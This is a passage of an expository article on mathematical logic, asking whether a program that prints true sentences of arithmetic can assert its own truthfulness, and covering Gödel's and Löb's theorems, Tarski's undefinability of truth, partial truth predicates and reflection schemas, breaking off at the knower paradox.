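# Can a reasoner assert that everything it outputs is true?

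## Reasoners that print sentences of arithmetic

Logicians have studied what a mechanical procedure can correctly state about the whole numbers since Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. They have also studied what such a procedure can state about itself, and in particular whether it can state that its own results are correct. Around the start of 2012, the computer scientist Paul Christiano posed this question as a game. A player writes a program that prints statements about the integers. The program should print as many true statements as it can, and it loses if it ever prints a false one. The question is whether a program that plays well may also print that everything it prints is true.

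By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, the language of arithmetic cannot fully express the claim that everything a program prints is true, though it can express weaker forms of it. Christiano's answer was that a program can print a weaker form if it does not print all of the consequences. Logicians and philosophers have defended several other answers.

*World's shortest explanation of Gödel's theorem* (2009) retells an older puzzle, related to this game, by the logician Raymond Smullyan. In it, a machine prints statements, some of them about what the machine prints. In the notation of *gödel's incompleteness illustrated* (2017), P(X) means that the machine can print the expression X, and PN(X) means that it can print the "norm" of X, which is the expression X(X). A tilde in front means "not". The sentence ~PN(~PN) therefore means that the machine cannot print the norm of ~PN, which is ~PN(~PN) itself.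 Printing this sentence would make it false, so a machine that prints only truths cannot print it, and the sentence is true.

Smullyan gave his machine special symbols for describing what it can print. Arithmetic has no such symbols, and most of Gödel's work went into showing that it does not need them.

### The language and its axioms

Here, a *reasoner* is a program that prints sentences of first-order arithmetic one after another, possibly forever. The language has a symbol 0 for zero, a stroke ′ for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, and the usual logical symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). The number 2 is officially written 0″, though ordinary digits are easier to read. Variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. This doesn't limit Christiano's game, because statements about negative integers can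 be translated into statements about natural numbers. "First-order" means that ∀ and ∃ apply only to numbers, not to sets of numbers.

The sentence ∃x (x + x = 6) is true, because 3 + 3 = 6, and ∃x (x + x = 7) is false. The vocabulary has no sign for "less than", but ∃z (x + z′ = y) holds exactly when x is less than y. One can also define "y is prime", and then write the claim that there are infinitely many primes as "for every x there is a prime y greater than x". Every sentence of the language is either true or false of the natural numbers, whether or not anyone can find out which.

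The standard axioms are those of *Peano arithmetic* (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* builds up in two stages. Seven basic axioms come first, under the name of Robinson arithmetic. Zero is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor; four equations then fix addition and multiplication:

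- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′
- x × 0 = 0
- x × y′ = (x × y) + x

These already yield 1 + 1 = 2, since 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0″. The second stage adds induction. For every formula φ(x), PA has the axiom

[φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′))] → ∀x φ(x).

By induction, if zero has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all numbers have it. Without induction one can prove 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and each further case separately, but not the general law ∀x (0 + x = x). With induction the law takes one line, because if 0 + x = x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but a program can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

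A program can therefore play the game well by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, testing whether each is a correct proof from the axioms of PA, and printing the last line of each one that is. This program, the PA-printer, never loses, because PA's axioms are true and its rules of proof lead only from truths to truths.

### Sentences as numbers

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, so a reasoner that prints them can describe its own output only if numbers can represent sentences and programs. Gödel gave every string of symbols a code number. If the symbols 0, ′ and = have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the string 0=0 corresponds to the sequence 1, 3, 1. Using these numbers as exponents on the first three primes gives the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorising 270 gives the string back. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, any other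 scheme would do as well, as long as the translation is mechanical. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of the sentence φ.

Programs come next. To settle whether a reasoner A prints the sentence with code x at step s, it is enough to run A for s steps and look. For every relation that a program can settle in this way there is a formula of arithmetic that holds of exactly the right numbers. Let Step_A(s, x) be that formula for A's printing. The *output predicate* of A is then

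Out_A(x): ∃s Step_A(s, x),

which means that A at some step prints the sentence with code x. If A prints 0=0 and halts, Out_A(x) is true of 270 and of no other number.

In *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, a formula "expresses" a relation if it is true of the right numbers, and "captures" it if the axioms can also prove each case. The output predicate expresses what A prints, but it does not always capture it in PA. If A prints φ, then PA proves Out_A(⌜φ⌝), because we can turn A's run up to the step where φ appears into a proof. If A never prints φ, then ¬Out_A(⌜φ⌝) is true, but its truth depends on infinitely many steps, and PA may not be able to prove it.

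### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

The formula Out_A contains a description of the program A. To print a sentence that contains Out_A, A would seem to need a complete description of itself inside itself, with room left for everything else. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this difficulty to building a factory that makes factories, which would apparently have to contain the plans for a factory and all the extra machinery.

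A program can obtain its own code by using one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as the material it acts on. Consider this command: *Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it writes out the command itself. Programs can do the same, and Stephen Kleene proved the general result, called the *recursion theorem*. For every program T that takes a program's code as one of its inputs, there is a program R that behaves exactly as T does when T receives R's code. A programmer can therefore always include the line "let c be the code of this program" and then compute with c.

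A reasoner can print sentences about its own output, and many of them are harmless. Suppose A obtains its own code, constructs the sentence "there is exactly one x such that Out_A(x)", prints it and halts. The sentence is true. If A had instead printed "there is no x such that Out_A(x)", the sentence would have been false.

Sentences can achieve the same feat without a program to fetch their code. The *diagonal lemma* states that for every formula ψ(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

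D ↔ ψ(⌜D⌝).

To construct D, let diag(n) be the code of the sentence formed by taking the formula with code n and replacing its free variable with the numeral for n. A program can compute diag, so arithmetic can express it, and there is a formula β(x) which means that ψ holds of diag(x). Let b be the code of β(x), and let D be the sentence β(b). By the definition of β, D holds exactly if ψ holds of diag(b). Since diag(b) is the code of β(b), which is D, D holds exactly if ψ holds of D's own code. The step from X to its norm in Smullyan's puzzle works the same way.

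The lemma shows that D and ψ(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth-value, not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking too literally the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property ψ. Agreement in truth-value is enough for the theorems that follow.

### Truthful, consistent, deductively closed

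A reasoner is *truthful* (logicians also say "sound") if it prints no sentence that is false of the natural numbers. It is *consistent* if it never prints both a sentence and its negation. It is *deductively closed* if it prints every logical consequence of what it prints. Truthfulness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation can't both be true. Some very simple programs show that no other implication holds between any two of these properties.

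| What the program prints | Truthful | Consistent | Deductively closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0=0, 1=1, 2=2 and so on | yes | yes | no |
| 0=1, and then it halts | no | yes | no |
| every sentence of the language | no | no | yes |
| every theorem of PA | yes | yes | yes |

The first program never prints (0=0 ∧ 1=1), though this follows from its first two lines. The second prints only one sentence, so it cannot contradict itself. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) gives another example of statements that are false but consistent, in which the leader of a state denies that one of his nuclear reactors is on fire. His denials are false from the first day, but he does not contradict himself until he confesses.

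Without deductive closure, consistency in this sense is a weak property. A program that prints only 0=0 and (0=0 → 0=1) is consistent, although the two sentences together imply 0=1. Textbooks treat several definitions of consistency as interchangeable, such as "no sentence is provable together with its negation" and "0=1 is not provable". These are equivalent for a deductively closed reasoner, which outputs every sentence if it outputs a contradiction, but not for reasoners in general.

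Arithmetic can express that A is consistent. The sentence *Con(A)* states that there is no x such that A prints both the sentence with code x and its negation:

¬∃x (Out_A(x) ∧ Out_A(neg(x))),

where neg(x) is the code of the negation of the sentence with code x.

### Gödel's two theorems for programs

One form of the first incompleteness theorem is that no truthful reasoner prints every true sentence of arithmetic. Given the code of any reasoner A, one can mechanically write down a sentence G such that, if A is truthful, G is true and A does not print it.

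The proof starts from "A does not print this sentence". Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Out_A(x). The result is a sentence G for which PA proves

G ↔ ¬Out_A(⌜G⌝).

Since the theorems of PA are true, G is true if and only if A does not print G. If A prints G, then G is false and A has printed a falsehood. A truthful A therefore does not print G, so G is true. A truthful A does not print ¬G either, because ¬G is false.

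The argument does not require A to have axioms, rules of inference or deductive closure. Aaronson points out in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* that the theorem likewise requires only that a proof method never yields falsehoods and that a computer can check its results, so it covers "heuristic explanations" as well as rigid derivations. The argument also implies that the game has no best player, because for any truthful A, another program can print everything A prints and G as well. That program is also truthful and beats A, but there is another truth that it cannot print.

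One can prove the same result without the diagonal lemma by reasoning directly about programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If a truthful reasoner printed the correct verdict in every case, a program could decide the question by waiting for the reasoner to print the verdict. Every truthful reasoner therefore omits some true sentence about halting. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) calls such arguments "the computer scientist's proofs" because they derive incompleteness from undecidability.

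We can't tell from this argument which sentence is missing, but Oberhoff gives one. In terms of reasoners, he constructs a program P that takes a program X as input, searches A's output for the sentence "X does not halt when it runs on its own code", and halts if it finds that sentence. When P runs on its own code, it halts if A ever prints that this run does not halt, which would make A's sentence false. So a truthful A never prints the sentence, the run never halts, and the sentence is true. The sentence is in effect "A does not print this sentence", expressed as a claim about a program. The UNC course note *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011) gives essentially the same proof in a few lines.

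Consistency cannot replace truthfulness for reasoners in general. By the recursion theorem, there is a program A whose only output is its own sentence G. A is consistent because it prints only one sentence, but that sentence is false. The usual textbook version therefore also requires that A is deductively closed and prints the axioms of PA. If such an A prints G, then Out_A(⌜G⌝) is true and PA proves it, so A prints it too. PA also proves that Out_A(⌜G⌝) implies ¬G, so A prints ¬G and is inconsistent. To show that A does not print ¬G either, Gödel needed a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed that assumption in 1936 by using a cleverer sentence, roughly "for every proof of me there is a shorter disproof".

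Suppose that A is consistent and deductively closed, that it prints the axioms of PA, and that PA can prove three elementary facts about A's output predicate, called the derivability conditions. Then, by the second incompleteness theorem, A does not print Con(A).

The idea is to formalize the argument just given in PA. The reasoning from "A is consistent" to "A does not print G" uses only simple facts about programs and proofs, so PA proves Con(A) → ¬Out_A(⌜G⌝), and hence Con(A) → G. If A printed Con(A), it would also print G by deductive closure. A consistent A of this kind does not print G, so it does not print Con(A) either. An inconsistent A prints every sentence, including Con(A).

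Since PA does not prove its own consistency, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not produce a contradiction. A program that prints all theorems of the enlarged system is consistent and deductively closed, but it is not truthful, because it prints that the PA-printer contradicts itself. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) gives the parallel example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. This system implies that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC halts, although the machine runs forever if ZFC is consistent.

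The theorem fails without the condition about elementary facts. Consider a modified PA-printer that, before printing a theorem, checks whether it has already printed a sentence that directly contradicts it, and skips the theorem if so. PA proves that this program never prints both a sentence and its negation, because the check prevents it. Since PA is consistent, the program never skips anything, and its output is exactly the set of theorems of PA. It therefore prints a true statement of its own consistency, although it is deductively closed and prints all of PA. The original PA-printer has the same set of outputs but does not print the corresponding statement about itself. The two statements describe different programs, and PA cannot prove that the modified one never skips a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same phenomenon for a notion of provability due to Rosser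 and, following Solomon Feferman, calls the second theorem "intensional" because it depends on how one describes a system as well as on what the system proves.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a cousin of Gödel's sentence. The diagonal lemma also yields a sentence that is equivalent, provably in PA, to its own provability in PA. Is that sentence provable? Neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Martin Löb settled the question in 1955 by proving something more general, now known as *Löb's theorem*:

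If PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ", then PA proves φ.

Henkin's sentence meets the condition, so PA proves it.

Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "φ is provable in PA", or equivalently "the PA-printer prints φ". The proof uses three *derivability conditions*.

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof is a finite object that one can check step by step, and PA is strong enough to carry out the check.
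2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one obtains a proof of ψ by joining the two and adding ψ as a last line. PA can establish this fact about proofs.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, but now as a theorem of PA: the argument that whatever is provable is provably provable goes through inside PA. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the details take about a dozen tedious pages.

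The same book introduces Löb's proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa ...". Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we are supposing that S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. This is Curry's paradox. Löb's proof turns the paradox into a theorem by replacing "true", which arithmetic cannot define, with "provable", which it can.

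Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence S is equivalent in PA to "if S is provable, then φ". PA proves each of the following lines.

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), from one half of line 1 by the first condition.
3. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 2 by the second condition, applied twice.
4. □S → □□S, by the third condition.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
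6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
7. S, from line 6 and the other half of line 1.
8. □S, from line 7 by the first condition.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 6. It also works for any deductively closed reasoner A that prints the axioms of PA and whose output predicate satisfies the three conditions, if we replace "φ is provable in PA" with "A prints φ".

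The second incompleteness theorem for PA is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0=1. The sentence □(0=1) → 0=1 amounts to the claim that 0=1 is not provable in PA, or in other words that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove 0=1.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a less extreme case. The sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" is true, because everything PA proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves that sentence only if it proves the conjecture itself.

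## Why arithmetic cannot say it in full, and what it can say instead

The sentence "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture holds" means that the PA-printer is right about one sentence, if it prints it. To claim that a reasoner A is right about every sentence it prints, one would like to write

∀x (Out_A(x) → True(x)).

Arithmetic can define the output predicate Out_A, but the full assertion also needs a *truth predicate*, a formula True(x) that holds of the code of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true. Tarski proved in 1933 that arithmetic does not have one.

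### Tarski's theorem

Suppose that there is such a formula True(x). Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L for which PA proves

L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

The theorems of PA are true, so L is true if and only if True(x) does not hold of L's code. But we supposed that True(x) holds of L's code if and only if L is true. Then L is true if and only if it is not true, which is impossible. So no formula of arithmetic is a truth predicate.

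L is an arithmetical version of the liar, "this sentence is not true". The English version is a paradox, and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it. But every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false of the natural numbers, so we must reject the supposition that True(x) exists.

Gödel's sentence G comes from the same construction with Out_A in place of True. It leads to no contradiction because a sentence can be true without A printing it. Tarski's theorem gives another proof that truthful reasoners are incomplete. A formula of arithmetic defines the set of sentences A prints, but no formula defines the set of true sentences, so the two sets differ. If A prints only true sentences, it must therefore omit some of them.

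### No formula picks out the truthful programs

No formula of arithmetic defines which programs are truthful, not even one that avoids defining truth first. Arithmetic can define some other properties of programs that no program can decide. Halting is one of them, since the formula "there is a step s at which program e has halted" holds of exactly the programs that halt.

Suppose an arithmetic formula S(e) holds exactly when the program with code e prints only truths. For each sentence with code x, let p(x) be the code of the program that prints this sentence and halts. A program can compute p(x) from x, so arithmetic can express the relation between them. Since the program p(x) prints only that sentence, S(p(x)) holds exactly when the sentence is true. S(p(x)) would therefore be a truth predicate for arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out, so no such formula S exists.

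The recursion theorem gives a more direct proof, using a program version of the liar paradox. The program computes its own code d, prints the sentence ¬S(d) and halts. If the program is truthful, then S(d) is true, so the one sentence it prints is false. If it is not truthful, then ¬S(d) is true, and since it prints nothing else, it is truthful.

Both proofs concern a formula that works for all programs. For a single program A, it is easy to find a sentence with the same truth-value as "A is truthful". The sentence 0=0 works if A is truthful, and 0=1 works if it isn't. But A doesn't assert its own truthfulness by printing 0=0. The match in truth-value has to be established separately, and adding one false line to A's output would break it.

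Even provably equivalent sentences can express different things. In *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, the philosophers Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) discuss the habit of speaking of "the" Gödel sentence of a theory because all such sentences are provably equivalent. They remark that by this standard one could also speak of "the" theorem of PA, since PA proves any two of its theorems equivalent.

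If a sentence expresses A's truthfulness, someone who accepts it and learns that A has printed φ should at least be able to conclude φ. The sentence 0=0 does not permit this conclusion.

### Levels of complexity

Arithmetic can define truth for some of its sentences, depending on their quantifiers. A quantifier is *bounded* if it ranges only over the numbers below some given number, as in "for every x less than 1000". If all the quantifiers in a sentence are bounded, a program can determine whether it is true by checking finitely many cases.

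A *Σ_n sentence* starts with n alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers, the first being "there is", and any quantifiers after those blocks are bounded. A *Π_n sentence* is the same but starts with "for all". Goldbach's conjecture is Π_1, because one can test each even number separately. "For every x there is a prime greater than x" is Π_2, and the false sentence "there is an x such that no y greater than x is prime" is Σ_2.

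A program can put any sentence of arithmetic into one of these forms by moving its quantifiers to the front. It can also add quantifiers over unused variables, so every Σ_n or Π_n sentence counts as both Σ_(n+1) and Π_(n+1).

Con(A) is near the bottom of this scale. With the quantifiers at the front, it becomes

∀x ∀s ∀t ¬(Step_A(s, x) ∧ Step_A(t, neg(x))).

This has one block of unbounded quantifiers, so Con(A) is a Π_1 sentence. (Strictly, s and t must here be codes of whole runs of A, so that bounded quantifiers suffice to write Step_A.)

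### Truth one level at a time

Let Check be a program that takes a sentence with only bounded quantifiers and computes whether it is true. An *instance* of a sentence results from deleting its first block of quantifiers and replacing the variables they bound with particular numbers. For example, 7 × 7 = 49 is an instance of ∃y (y × y = 49).

A Σ_1 sentence is true if and only if it has a true instance, and Check can recognise a true instance. So one can define truth for Σ_1 sentences as the success of a search:

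TrΣ_1(x) means that x is a Σ_1 sentence and there are numbers z and r such that z is an instance of x and r is a run of Check on z that ends with the answer "true".

For Π_1 sentences the search must never turn up a false instance:

TrΠ_1(x): x is a Π_1 sentence, and for all z and r, if z is an instance of x and r is a finished run of Check on z, then r ends with the answer "true".

The truth definition for each further level uses the one for the level below. Deleting the first block of quantifiers from a Σ_(n+1) sentence and replacing the freed variables with numerals leaves a Π_n sentence, and truth for those is already defined.

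- TrΣ_(n+1)(x): x is a Σ_(n+1) sentence, and there is an instance z of x such that TrΠ_n(z).
- TrΠ_(n+1)(x): x is a Π_(n+1) sentence, and for every instance z of x, TrΣ_n(z).

Under the definition of TrΠ_2, the sentence "for every x there is a prime greater than x" is true if all of its instances satisfy TrΣ_1. For example, the instance "there is a prime greater than 100" satisfies TrΣ_1 because a search finds 101.

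Each step adds one quantifier block to the definition, just as it adds one to the sentences that the definition covers. The formula TrΣ_n is therefore itself Σ_n, and TrΠ_n is Π_n. For every Σ_n sentence φ, PA proves

TrΣ_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ,

which is the condition that Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, uses to define a truth predicate for Σ_n sentences.

The liar sentence causes no contradiction here. Applying the diagonal lemma to the Π_n formula ¬TrΣ_n(x) gives a sentence L_n. The lemma need not add any quantifier blocks because, as *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) notes in its proof of the lemma, PA can prove that diag(x) always has exactly one value. One can therefore write "ψ holds of diag(x)" either as "there is a v that equals diag(x), and ψ holds of v" or as "for every v, if v equals diag(x), then ψ holds of v", and choose whichever fits the first quantifier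 of ψ. So L_n can be a Π_n sentence, outside the range of TrΣ_n. It amounts to "this sentence is not a true Σ_n sentence", and it is true because it is not a Σ_n sentence.

Arithmetic cannot define truth for all sentences as "x satisfies TrΣ_n for some n", because the n in TrΣ_n is part of the name of a formula, not a variable of arithmetic. The formulas for different n have different numbers of quantifiers, and joining them all would take an infinitely long "or".

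No other arithmetic formula can define truth for all arithmetic sentences either. Any formula T(x) has a fixed number k of quantifier blocks, so it is either Σ_k or Π_k. If it is Σ_k, the diagonal lemma gives a Π_k sentence D that is equivalent to ¬T(⌜D⌝), so T(x) gives the wrong answer about D. The same argument works with Σ and Π exchanged, so every formula with k blocks fails for some sentence with k blocks.

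### Truthfulness one level at a time

The partial truth predicates let one write a sentence *T_n* meaning that every Σ_n sentence A prints is true:

∀x (Out_A(x) ∧ x is a Σ_n sentence → TrΣ_n(x)).

To find its complexity, recall that Out_A(x) stands for ∃s Step_A(s, x). A "there is" in the "if" part of a conditional becomes a "for all" when one moves it to the front: "if A prints x at some step, then …" is equivalent to "for every step s, if A prints x at s, then …". So T_n is equivalent to

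∀x ∀s (Step_A(s, x) ∧ x is a Σ_n sentence → TrΣ_n(x)).

The part in brackets is as complex as TrΣ_n, which has n alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first being "there is". The two universal quantifiers in front add one more block, so T_n is a Π_(n+1) sentence.

T_n is about Σ_n sentences but is not itself one, so a reasoner can print T_n without adding to the sentences whose truth T_n asserts. The first sentence in the series that covers T_n is T_(n+2), because T_n is a Π_(n+1) sentence and every Π_(n+1) sentence is also Σ_(n+2). However many of these sentences a reasoner prints, none of them covers itself.

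If A prints only Σ_n sentences for some n, then T_n fully expresses its truthfulness. For example, the program that prints 0=0, 1=1, 2=2 and so on prints only Σ_1 sentences, so it is truthful if and only if T_1 is true. But a reasoner that prints only Σ_n sentences cannot print T_n, because T_n is not a Σ_n sentence. The PA-printer has no highest level, so no single T_n fully expresses its truthfulness.

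### A version that applies to itself

The situation changes if Π_n sentences take the place of Σ_n sentences. Let U_n be the sentence that every Π_n sentence A prints is true:

∀x ∀s (Step_A(s, x) ∧ x is a Π_n sentence → TrΠ_n(x)).

TrΠ_n already starts with "for all", so the quantifiers in front of it merge with its first block. U_n is therefore a Π_n sentence, and if A prints U_n, then U_n applies to itself.

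Its truth then depends in part on its own truth. The *truth-teller*, "this sentence is true", has the same pattern. Unlike the liar, it can consistently be called either true or false. In arithmetic, however, every sentence has a definite truth-value. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic II*, Halbach and Visser (2014) study sentences that ascribe Σ_n or Π_n truth to themselves. According to Halbach's later account of these results, PA refutes the natural truth-teller for Σ_n and proves the one for Π_n.

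The Σ_n truth-teller is false and the Π_n truth-teller is true, because codes are natural numbers and cannot get smaller forever. Suppose the Σ_n truth-teller is true. By the definition of TrΣ_n, it has a true instance of the form "the sentence with code k is a true instance of the truth-teller", for some number k. So the sentence with code k is another true instance, and its code is smaller, because the numeral for k appears inside the first instance. The same argument applied to k gives a still smaller code, and so on without end. This is impossible, so the truth-teller has no true instance and is false. Similarly, a false instance of the Π_n truth-teller would lead to a false instance with a smaller code, so it has no false instances and is true.

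This argument also shows that if A prints U_n and every other Π_n sentence A prints is true, then U_n is true. If U_n were false, it would have a false instance. Each false instance of U_n refers to a smaller false instance of some Π_n sentence A prints, and that sentence must be U_n because the others are true. The instances cannot keep getting smaller forever, so U_n has no false instance.

The result depends on details that are normally ignored. The argument assumes that the code of a sentence is larger than any number whose numeral appears in it, and that the truth predicate is built as described above. Halbach reports an example, which he credits to McGee, where a different truth predicate gives the opposite result. A Σ_1 sentence is true if and only if it is provable in a certain fragment of PA with less induction, and PA can prove this equivalence. So "provable in the fragment" is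 also a truth predicate for Σ_1 sentences. By Löb's theorem, the truth-teller built from this predicate is provable, although the natural Σ_1 truth-teller is refutable.

Grabmayr and colleagues observe that every Σ_n sentence, including 0=0 and 0=1, is provably equivalent to its own truth, so this equivalence is not enough to define a truth-teller. They also require the sentence to contain a term that refers to the sentence itself, but they show that this condition still admits accidental cases that behave differently from the systematic ones.

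### The reflection schema

There is a way to do without truth predicates altogether. For a particular sentence φ, one can replace "φ is true" with φ itself. The *reflection schema* for A is the list of all sentences of the form

Out_A(⌜φ⌝) → φ,

one for each sentence φ of arithmetic. The sentence about Goldbach's conjecture is one member of this list for the PA-printer.

A is truthful if and only if every sentence in the list is true. If A prints a false sentence φ, then the list's sentence for φ is false, and otherwise every sentence in the list is true. The sentences T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on are also all true exactly when A is truthful. Both versions use infinitely many sentences to express the claim, and no single sentence of arithmetic asserts them all.

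Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy made this point in 1968, in a passage quoted by Halbach (2026) in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*. They called the schema the "local" reflection principle. The "global" principle is the single sentence that everything provable is true, and stating it requires a truth predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* likewise says that the schema expresses a system's soundness at least partially, while the global principle, stated with a truth predicate added to the language, expresses it fully.

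One might still hope to find, for a particular reasoner, a single true sentence of arithmetic from which the whole schema follows. For the PA-printer there is none. Suppose that σ is a sentence such that PA together with σ proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Take ¬σ as φ. Then:

1. PA + σ proves "if PA proves ¬σ, then ¬σ".
2. PA + σ also proves σ, so it proves that PA does not prove ¬σ.
3. PA does not prove ¬σ if and only if PA + σ is consistent, and PA can prove this equivalence. So PA + σ proves its own consistency.
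4. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA + σ is inconsistent. So PA proves ¬σ, and σ is false.

This gives a sharper answer to the suggestion that 0=0 might express the truthfulness of the PA-printer. Many true sentences have the same truth-value as that claim, but none of them, when added to PA, lets us conclude φ from "the PA-printer prints φ" for every φ.

### How the three compare

Consistency is much weaker than truthfulness. If a program A prints only the false sentence "there is a largest prime" and halts, Con(A) is true because A prints only one sentence. T_1 is also true, because A prints no Σ_1 sentences. But "there is a largest prime" is a Σ_2 sentence, so T_2 is false, and so is the member of the reflection schema for that sentence. Using false sentences of higher complexity gives programs for which T_1 through T_n are true and T_{n+1} is false.

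If a reasoner is deductively closed, its consistency guarantees that some of its outputs are true, but not all of them. Suppose that A is consistent and deductively closed and prints the axioms of PA. Then every Π_1 sentence it prints is true. If A printed a false one, some number k would be a counterexample. PA can verify this, so A would print that k is a counterexample. A would also print that k is not a counterexample, because that follows from the false sentence, and so A would be inconsistent. For such reasoners, Con(A) is equivalent to U_1.

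A program can print false Σ_1 sentences even if Con(A) is true of it. For example, the program that prints all theorems of PA plus "PA is inconsistent" prints that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, and it also prints, for each particular number, that this number does not code one. No finite selection of these sentences yields a contradiction, so Con(A) is true of this program, but T_1 is false.

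T_n implies the members of the reflection schema for all Σ_n sentences, because PA proves TrΣ_n(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for each of them. The reverse does not hold, even for reasoners that print only very simple sentences. Consider a program that does the following at each step k:

- It prints k=k.
- If k is the code of a proof of 0=1 in PA, it also prints ¬(k=k).

Since PA is consistent, the second instruction never takes effect, and the program is truthful. PA proves every member of the reflection schema for this program. The member for 5=5 is trivial because PA proves 5=5. For ¬(5=5), PA proves that 5 does not code a proof of 0=1, and therefore that the program never prints this sentence. For any sentence of another form, PA also proves that the program never prints it. Yet PA proves neither T_1 nor Con(A) for this program, because each implies that PA is consistent. Each member of the schema covers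 only one sentence, and PA cannot combine them into a statement about all sentences.

If PA can prove that a reasoner A is deductively closed, a single member of the schema is enough for consistency. Such a reasoner would print 0=1 if it printed any contradiction, so "if A prints 0=1, then 0=1" implies Con(A). T_1 implies Con(A) for the same reason. Without closure, T_1 does not guarantee consistency. For example, a program that prints only "there is a largest prime" and its negation contradicts itself, but T_1 is true of it because it prints no Σ_1 sentence.

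| Sentence | Content | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Con(A) | A never prints both a sentence and its negation | Π_1 |
| T_n | Every Σ_n sentence that A prints is true | Π_(n+1) |
| U_n | Every Π_n sentence that A prints is true | Π_n |
| Reflection schema | If A prints φ, then φ (one sentence for each φ) | Rises with φ, without limit |
| "A is truthful", by one formula for all programs | Every sentence that A prints is true | No such formula in arithmetic |

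## The view that no consistent reasoner can assert it

Suppose a program A starts from the axioms of PA, adds the whole reflection schema for itself, which asserts that everything A prints is true, and prints everything that follows. Such a program is easy to write because the recursion theorem gives it access to its own code, and therefore to the formula Out_A. The program prints 0=1 and, eventually, every other sentence of the language.

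By Löb's theorem, A prints φ whenever it prints "if A prints φ, then φ". A prints this conditional for every φ, so it also prints every φ, including the false ones. A consistent reasoner of the same kind can print such a conditional about its own output only when it prints φ anyway, so the conditional adds nothing.

Anyone who thinks a reasoner should be deductively closed can conclude that the answer to Christiano's question is no. A closed reasoner that contains PA may be truthful, and an observer may know that it is, but the reasoner cannot print that it is truthful and stay consistent.

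### A shorter argument

Halbach gives a proof that needs less than Löb's theorem does. Let A be any deductively closed reasoner that prints the axioms of PA, and suppose it prints its own reflection schema. Then A prints each of these lines.

1. γ ↔ ¬Out_A(⌜γ⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Out_A(⌜γ⌝) → γ, from the reflection schema.
3. ¬Out_A(⌜γ⌝), because by lines 1 and 2 Out_A(⌜γ⌝) implies both γ and ¬γ.
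4. γ, from lines 1 and 3.
5. Out_A(⌜γ⌝), because A prints γ, and PA proves every true sentence of this form.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The proof uses a single member of the schema, the one for γ, and only the first derivability condition, which holds for every program. Löb's theorem rules out every non-trivial member of the schema, but it needs all three conditions.

The difference matters for the modified PA-printer, which escapes the second incompleteness theorem by checking its output for contradictions, but doesn't escape Halbach's argument. If it printed the reflection sentence for its own γ, it would be inconsistent. So some descriptions of a program make its consistency provable, but none makes its whole reflection schema provable.

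The same holds for some single sentences that assert truthfulness up to a level. The diagonal lemma can supply a Π_1 sentence γ, and then U_1 and T_2 each imply line 2. So a consistent, deductively closed reasoner that contains PA prints neither.

This obstacle concerns a reasoner's trust in its own outputs. A program that prints the consequences of PA together with the reflection schema for the PA-printer is truthful, because everything in that schema is true. But this program is not the PA-printer, and it does not print the reflection schema for its own outputs.

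### The knower paradox

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a related argument about knowledge that does not mention programs. They found it while studying the surprise test paradox, in which a teacher announces a test on a day that the students cannot know beforehand. Reducing the number of possible days to zero turns the announcement into the sentence "you know that this sentence is false".

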